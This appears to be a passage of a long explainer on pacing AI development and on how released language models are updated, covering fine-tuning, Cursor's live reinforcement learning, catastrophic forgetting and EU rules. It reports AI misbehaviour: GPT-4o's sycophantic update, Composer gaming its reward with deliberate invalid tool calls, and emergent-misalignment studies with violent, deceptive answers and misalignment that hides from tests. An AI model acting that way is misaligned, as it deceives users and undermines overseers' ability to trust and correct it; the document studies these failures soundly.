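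Amodei's main answer is to put independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. He argues in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that they could check in detail whether a company follows the training and safety practices it describes. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Staff with access to training schedules and computer logs could confirm the start of a pretraining run fairly easily. To check the 14-day rule, they would also need to see what researchers were using the new model for.

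The commentator thezvi welcomes the evaluators but says companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk assessments and audits will restrain companies much, since a company could write its reports to satisfy the rules without following their spirit. Amodei likewise says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and he sees this as a reason to make the rules law.

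### Will rivals wait?

A company that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese companies seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If he is right, a six-week delay would use up a large part of one American company's lead over another, and a 90-day delay could use up all of it.

Google did not appear to be slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said in September that an earlier version of the plan pointed to "the right path forward". Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Responding to critics, one of its executives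 said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

A law would solve the problem among American companies, because all of them would have to wait. But Tech Trenches points out that a large company can afford the tests and delays much more easily than a small one trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that the plan gives regulators great power over AI without explaining who would control the regulators.

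An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips.

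That reply is weaker when the waits are repeated. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next American model by its full length and Chinese developers lost no time, a lead of six to 12 months would be gone after two to six generations of models. This estimate is pessimistic, because American researchers would keep working with their older models during each wait. Chinese developers might also progress more slowly if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

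## What can be changed in a released model without starting again?

A developer can change a released model's behaviour in minutes by rewriting its instructions, or teach it a new language in a couple of weeks by training it further. The table lists the main methods, starting with the two that leave the weights unchanged. The times exclude testing, and the costs in the last two rows depend heavily on the model's size.

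| Method | Time | Computing cost | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions or filters | minutes to days | close to zero | tone, rules, a few recent facts | new abilities |
| Search and stored memory | minutes, once the system exists | a little extra on each request | current facts, users' preferences | skills that are hard to put into words |
| Editing facts in the weights | seconds to minutes | a few dollars at most | single facts | consequences of those facts |
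| Small fine-tune | minutes to hours | a few dollars to a few thousand | format, style, one narrow task | large numbers of new facts |
| New round of post-training | hours for a small update, weeks for a full round | hundreds of thousands of dollars and up | reasoning, agent work, general behaviour | subjects missing from pretraining |
| Continued pretraining | days to weeks, plus new post-training | tens of thousands of dollars and up | a new language or field | limits of the model's size and design |

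### Instructions, search and memory

Anthropic used new instructions to tell Claude Opus 5 about an event that happened after its training data ended. Developers can also automate the writing of instructions. In a method called GEPA, software runs the model on a set of tasks, has a model revise the instructions based on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score best.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares GEPA with seven other ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. One test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, all made after the model's training data ended. GEPA did best on the changed facts, which it wrote into the prompt, but its answers scored only 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. The model also got worse at facts that had not changed.

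Instructions also take up space in the model's input, and they can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Filters are even more limited, because they can block a dangerous answer but can't correct a wrong one.

Search software can handle far more information. It splits documents into passages and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each request, it finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's own and adds their text to the model's input. If someone replaces an outdated document, the model can use the new version on the next request.

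A released model can also improve by using stored notes from earlier work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) turned each finished task into short written rules that the model could look up later. They tested this on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 without changing the weights. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated, while the same models with a fixed set of documents did not improve. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have an interest in the result. But written notes also helped in the Qwen comparison, where a larger Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step jobs in an email app with a playbook drawn from earlier attempts, and 32.4% without one.

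Memory systems can also retrieve the wrong notes. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory often leads the model to end an answer with something irrelevant.

### Editing a fact in the weights

The remaining methods all change the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main problem with doing this to a model in use is the loss of its certification, rather than the chip time. The model's test results, safety review and perhaps outside approval all apply to one particular set of weights. The paper proposes changing the weights only within limits that leave the released file unchanged. The model's behaviour still changes, though, so the old safety tests may no longer be a good guide to it.

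Editing replaces a single fact by calculation, without an ordinary training run. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents a subject, called the key *k*, goes into a matrix of weights *W*, and a list that carries facts about the subject comes out. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a researcher finds the key for "Eiffel Tower" and then searches for an output *v* that makes the model name Rome as the location. In simplified form, the update is

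new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. Keys orthogonal to *k* give the same output as before. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, also adjusts the update to disturb other common keys as little as possible. An edit takes seconds or minutes on one chip. A later method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once.

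Edited models often miss the consequences of a new fact. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still recommend it to visitors to Paris. The developer also has to list every fact that has changed, so editing works better for a few corrections than for a year's worth of news.

### Small fine-tunes

A small fine-tune trains the model on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The developer can adjust all the weights or use a method called LoRA, which freezes them and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If one thin matrix has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 weights in total, less than 1% as many. They fit in a small separate file, which the developer can remove if something goes wrong.

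The training itself can be very quick. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the examples, takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about three minutes on one H100 chip at 40% utilisation. Preparing the examples and testing the result usually take much longer.

In the Qwen comparison, fine-tuning worked much better for a procedure than for a list of facts. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model completed none of the three-step email tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40%.

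The Wikipedia test gave each method 500 changed facts at a time. Of the methods that retrained the weights, reinforcement learning did best, but it beat the untrained model by only 1.6 points on average. A method designed to keep the model stable by using its previous version as a teacher did worse and also damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Larger models may learn facts more easily, but for now search looks like the better way to keep models current.

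### New post-training on the same base

A full round of post-training can improve a model much more. Olmo 3.1 took 21 more days of reinforcement learning, and commercial developers have released updates of this kind only weeks apart. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*) and Grok 4.6 about five weeks later.

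Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI* attributes the model's improvement over Grok 4.5 to a longer supplemental training run, fine-tuning on examples that Grok 4.5 had written, and reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 54% to 65.9%. Some of the work on Grok 4.6 may have started before Grok 4.5 came out.

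The coding company Cursor has reused base models twice. Its Composer 1.5 used the same base model as Composer 1 but had 20 times as much reinforcement learning, according to Digital Magazin's *Cursor Composer 1.5*. This post-training took more computation than the base model's pretraining.

Cursor then switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for Composer 2. It launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026), and Composer 2.5 followed on the same base 60 days later. In the Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor executive Lee Robinson says the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. By that figure, Cursor's own training took about three times as much computation as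 making the base, so an update on an existing base can still require a lot of computation.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as before and a new way of correcting specific mistakes. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point, then trained the model to behave the same way without the reminder. This feedback is more precise than a single score for the whole rollout.

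Researchers disagree about how much post-training can improve a base model. Some think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the average score should rise while the best score from many attempts stays about the same. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that both rose. That is evidence of new ability in programming, where the model can practise on a huge number of tasks, but it doesn't follow that post-training can make up for a language or field largely missing from pretraining.

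### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor also updates its models between major versions by training them on how customers respond. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the coding tool Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The company first used this method for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is

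0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

The training works best on data from the current weights, so Cursor has to give each checkpoint to users before training the next. Cursor handled more than 400 million requests a day, so releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took only 1.5 to 2 hours. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

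*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for whole coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

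The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. The typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two widely used public tests. Cursor releases the checkpoint only if the tests show no significant decline. It has also compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. In these comparisons for Composer 1.5, the number of edits that survived in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and it is unclear how many updates they took.

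Five hours between checkpoints is enough time for automated tests but not for a long outside review. During the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations, Cursor could release more than 130 checkpoints. Reviewers would have to test the updating process itself or accept that their results applied to an old version.

Live training also gives the model new ways to earn a good score without doing good work. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

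Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer jobs, which would slow live training updates. Long tasks delay ordinary reinforcement learning for the same reason.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on a large amount of new text. It can add a language or a technical field that the original data barely covered. Developers normally repeat post-training afterwards, because the model does not learn to be a good assistant from the new text.

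*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the Indian company Gnani.AI improved an Nvidia base model's command of eight Indian languages. The developers first added 32,000 tokens to the model's vocabulary, so that the same text in those languages took 39% fewer tokens. They then trained the model on 1.27 trillion tokens in three stages. The times below assume that all 256 chips ran throughout.

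| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on 256 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of Indian-language and English text | 974 billion | about 25,147 | 4.1 days |
| Higher-quality text | 195 billion | about 4,988 | 19 hours |
| Long documents | 100 billion | 4,977 | 19 hours |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not comparable | about 17,205 | 2.8 days |

Learning the new vocabulary took another 139 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning took 763. In total, the training used about 53,200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $106,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed.

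That figure leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries, experiments, the computing used for translation, and models that the company didn't release. It also excludes Nvidia's original pretraining, which made such a low figure possible. One experiment used 120 billion tokens, which would take about 3,100 GPU-hours in a single run at the speed of the broad training stage. The developers also threw away a fine-tuning run after finding an error in the data. The whole project must have taken considerably more computing and much longer than the eight and a half days in the table.

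Another reason the model took little compute to train is that it uses only 3.3 billion of its 31.8 billion weights for each token. A model that used ten times as many per token would need roughly ten times the GPU-hours to train on the same text.

After continued pretraining, accuracy on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, rose from 40.6% to 53.2%, while the average on nine English tests fell by 2.7 points. Continued pretraining can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In an experiment for Composer 2, Cursor's researchers gave a smaller model three amounts of extra training on code. The better the model became at predicting code, the more it gained from the same round of reinforcement learning. But extra text can't change the size or design of the network, so a developer who wants a better architecture usually has to start again.

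### How old is a model's knowledge at release?

Developers can add recent text late in training, but even new models are usually months behind the news.

| Model | Release | End of training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | November 2024 | about 8 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2025 | about 2 months |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | December 2024 for web pretraining, June 2025 for a midtraining crawl | about 11 and 5 months |
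| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about May 2026 for web pages, 6 August for the latest data | about 4 months and 4 weeks |

The short gaps can be misleading. Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge reliable only through January 2025, eight months before release. For Olmo 3 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest data probably covered much less than the main web collection. Four models are also too few to show whether the gap is shrinking.

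A model's knowledge continues to age after release. If its web data ends four months before launch and the developer replaces the model four months after launch, the data will be eight months old by then. Monthly retraining could keep the model more current, but it can find today's news through search without retraining.

### Learning continually from use

Continual learning would let a model keep learning from its work without separate rounds of training. An agent that learned a company's unusual accounting rules on Monday could still apply them on Friday, and would handle similar problems better. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include continued pretraining and successive rounds of post-training.

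Cursor's updates come close to the narrower meaning, but the company collects data from many users, trains centrally and replaces the model for everyone. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that even monthly retraining on users' successful sessions would not count. Such retraining could produce a very good coding agent that still couldn't learn one customer's habits during the job.

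*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that updates a model's weights while the model is working. Real situations often can't be repeated, so the system saves each attempt and trains the model on it more than once. On an adversarial task, the updated model handled later situations better than a model that was only given earlier examples in its input, and it forgot less. The result is promising, but it comes from a single task.

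The Qwen comparison suggests that no current method works for every kind of learning. Rewriting the prompt was fast but often made the model worse at other things. Among the methods that change the model's weights, reinforcement learning was best at teaching changed facts, but it did badly at teaching the model to predict share prices from company filings, where the feedback was very noisy. A method that used the previous model as a teacher did better there, with about 62% accuracy on later years, but it was poor at replacing old facts. Both the playbook and fine-tuning helped with the email jobs, but success fell sharply as the jobs got longer. The fine-tuned model completed 40% of three-step jobs and 6.7% of ten-step ones.

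Constant learning would also make safety harder to check. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. If each customer's copy learned different things, a developer could no longer test one set of weights and expect the results to apply to every copy.

### Do models need continual learning?

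The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a basic limit. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares current AI agents to a line of beginners learning the saxophone. Each student tries to play once, then leaves notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument. The notes might become excellent, but none of the students has practised. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that this was a major obstacle.

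Patel found that a model gave good writing suggestions only after seeing him rewrite several paragraphs, and that it lost this understanding when the session ended. The commentator thezvi objects in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could save a set of good examples and give them to the model at the start of every session. *When Memories Get Good* expects this approach to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, as models get better at writing notes and finding details in long inputs. Developers already train models in a similar skill. Composer, for example, is trained to summarise its work when it runs out of space, and the training makes summaries that lead to success more likely.

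People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they need to learn a job thoroughly before they can do it well. A model that can reread hundreds of pages of notes for every task may not need to learn the job as thoroughly. If the developer also updates the model's weights every few weeks, it can train the most common lessons into them, and the notes only have to cover what is new or specific to one customer.

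Notes are probably enough for lessons that can be written as clear rules, as Tablan and colleagues' results suggest. The saxophone argument is stronger for skills that people can't easily explain, such as judging which research idea is worth a month of work. Frequent retraining can teach some of those skills, but Cursor's retraining relies on a huge number of users and quick feedback. A single research team would provide far less data and might wait weeks to learn whether an idea had worked. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, which would make the disagreement less important.

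In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models are less productive at ordinary jobs because of the learning abilities they lack. But he no longer expects this to delay superintelligence for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

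## What goes wrong when a released model is updated?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. It had tested the update and expected the change to be subtle, but the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the old version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, and the updates often combined many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately.

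The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal for reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers usually combine several reward signals, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.68. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75.

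These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early explanation is similar. OpenAI said that each change had looked good on its own, but that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | users seemed to like the new version |
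| Hands-on testing by experts | some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for excessive flattery | not part of the release process |

OpenAI trusted the user trial over the experts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this fault because, like the new reward signal, it relied largely on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

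The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This required no training, but it took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations.

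### How new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on new material damages abilities a model already had. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so changing them to improve one can harm another.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts to models with about 1.3 billion weights. The models learned the facts one at a time, each from a batch of 64 paraphrases. The researchers then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% when training adjusted all the weights, and by 71% when it adjusted only the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

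A third method reduced the fall to 11%, and the model learned at least as much. It used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model looks up only a few for each token. For each batch, the software gave every slot a score:

score = share of the batch's lookups that used the slot × log(1,001 ÷ (1 + number of ordinary batches that used it))

The ordinary batches were 1,000 samples of general web text. A slot used by all 1,000 scores zero, because log(1,001 ÷ 1,001) = 0. Training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots, which were used heavily for the new fact and rarely for ordinary text.

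The choice of slots mattered as well as their number. When Lin and colleagues chose the same number of slots only by how often the new batch used them, the model forgot more. The method needs a memory layer, which most models don't have, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding such layers to existing pretrained models, again with minimal forgetting.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains on the new tasks only by losing some of those abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answer probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values. The number of weights changed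 did not predict forgetting reliably.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already has some chance of giving, so the model's probabilities usually change less. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and also attributed it to training on the model's own answers. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning took longer to learn the new task, so developers short of time may have to accept more forgetting.

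Mixing in old data is simpler. In about 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that making 1% of the training mix old pretraining data was enough to prevent most forgetting. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and fitted a formula:

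rise in loss ≈ *A* × *D*^*β* ÷ ((1 + *Bp*) × *N*)^*α* + a small constant

*D* is the amount of new text, *N* the number of weights and *p* the share of old data. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject. For scientific papers, *B* is 544 and *α* is 0.74, so using 1% old data divides the main term by (1 + 5.44)^0.74, or about four. Adding that much old data takes little extra training, but a company fine-tuning someone else's model often doesn't have the original data. Lin and colleagues also argue that reusing old data becomes harder to manage as a model goes through more rounds of training.

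Professional developers seem to avoid the worst forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 post-trained models with their earlier checkpoints and found low to moderate forgetting overall. Losses were largest in knowledge and culture, while mathematics and logic often improved.

They also compared answers question by question, because average scores can hide losses. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right both before and after an update may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. Some of the lost knowledge may still be in the model but harder to retrieve. For example, one model trained for coding answered a question about American presidents and then carried on writing code.

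### Bad behaviour far from the training task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave violent or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each. One sentence began with a betrayal by a trusted person. The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and shooting them.

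GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six tests, most of all on deception, where the increase was 23 percentage points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, while three others did in one of the two.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns to play many characters during pretraining, and that training on harmful examples strengthens a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with evidence of a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced them in up to 45.4% of cases. The apparent purpose of the examples also matters, since the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same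 insecure code as material for a security course.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable, with consistent effects only above 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size when they trained eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour each update used up:

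shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. None of the eight models was large enough to test the 200-billion threshold, but the Ministral result is good evidence that small models can have the problem too. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8's result may also be misleading, because LoRA was applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

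### Preventing it, or only hiding it

Stopping training early can help prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other tasks. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint was still aligned and had at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide these checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

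Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the main test, and none could avoid this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The training task was close to the harmful behaviour that the test measured.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared ways of preventing the problem in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). The table gives the average reduction in misaligned answers across four harmful datasets.

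| Change to training | Reduction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an "evil" pattern to the model's internal activity, so that training has less reason to create one | 97% | mathematics accuracy fell from 66% to 38% in a reinforcement learning test, where normal training raised it to 91% |
| Adding 5% good examples, chosen because misaligned models find them unlikely | 94% | more incoherent answers than with the "evil" pattern |
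| Penalising movement away from the original model | 92% | the model couldn't learn arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| Adding 5% random good examples | 87% | more incoherent answers as the share of added data rises |
| Telling the model during training to be evil | 42% | weaker effect than in a larger model |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected good examples, which barely interfered with learning. But adding good data can also hide misalignment from tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to format its answers like Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

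They found a similar effect with recipes. A model trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. Further training on 10,000 good conversations also did not remove the problem from models trained on insecure code.

Kaczér and colleagues used eight standard questions in three formats, so their tests could miss bad behaviour that only appears in contexts resembling the training data. A developer checking whether a fix has worked should also test the model with prompts that resemble the suspect data.

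### How much testing to repeat

The size of an update is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Fine-tuning on 5,400 code examples can change how a model answers questions on almost any subject. At 1,000 tokens each, those examples would contain 5.4 million tokens, about a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Repeating every test for every update would use up much of the time saved by keeping the base model. In 2025, OpenAI described a layered approach in which each new version went through automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a small user trial. The company ran tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only on models that might be at the frontier. It limited red-teaming to those models and risky new products.

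This is sensible when an update is unlikely to add dangerous abilities. But developers have to decide which tests an update needs before they know everything it has changed. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and its safety tests focused mainly on malicious users.

Reusing the old tests and comparing average scores can also miss changes in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight more specific behaviours. Comparing an update with the previous version on each behaviour and question would catch more of these changes and could still be mostly automatic.

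Rare faults are harder to catch in testing. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even if each had only one conversation a week, about 50,000 of them would encounter the fault weekly. A gradual release limits the damage, but the developer has to wait for evidence at each step.

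### Fixed versions and retired models

Businesses often prefer an older model whose faults they know. An insurer might spend months checking that a model sorts claims correctly and returns answers in the format the company's software expects. A better model could still break that software or make different mistakes. Fixed model IDs, like Anthropic's, let customers delay switching until they have repeated their tests. But developers eventually stop running old versions, partly because each one needs chips and maintenance, and customers then have to switch, ready or not.

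Ordinary users can also object to an improvement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days after complaints. Some users had become attached to the older model's manner, and better test scores may matter little to someone who feels they have lost a familiar adviser. OpenAI had acknowledged in May that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus for the company a year earlier.

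### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot replace or delete the copies people download. It can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. Olmo 3.1 did much better than Olmo 3 on its developers' safety tests, but anyone who kept the original weights still has the less safe model. Users can also fine-tune their copies, which may remove safeguards or cause emergent misalignment.

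Even a company that keeps its weights private can't undo every effect of a bad update by restoring an old version. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier research in which misalignment spread from one model to another through training data. If a faulty model has spent a week writing training examples for its successor, the developer also has to find those examples and decide whether to discard them. The problem grows as models do more of the work of building their successors.

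### When a modified model counts as new in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that another company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. For Olmo 3, the threshold would be about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to pretrain the model on about 1.8 trillion more tokens.

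Most fine-tuning is far below this threshold, but Cursor's training for Composer 2 used about three times the base model's computation, which is probably about nine times the threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk.

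A company that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company has to meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Those obligations also cover safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

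The one-third test does not apply to a model's original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that later training by that provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would therefore not have counted as a new model, however much computation it used. The provider still has to keep its documentation up to date.

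The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or border control. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that most of these rules will apply from December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a major update could bring an older system under the rules.

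Computation is a poor indicator of danger, although it is easy to measure and a high threshold spares thousands of small companies from paperwork. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned used a tiny fraction of the original computation, so an outside company could make the same change without becoming the model's provider under the one-third test.

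## Does the need to retrain prevent or slow an intelligence explosion?

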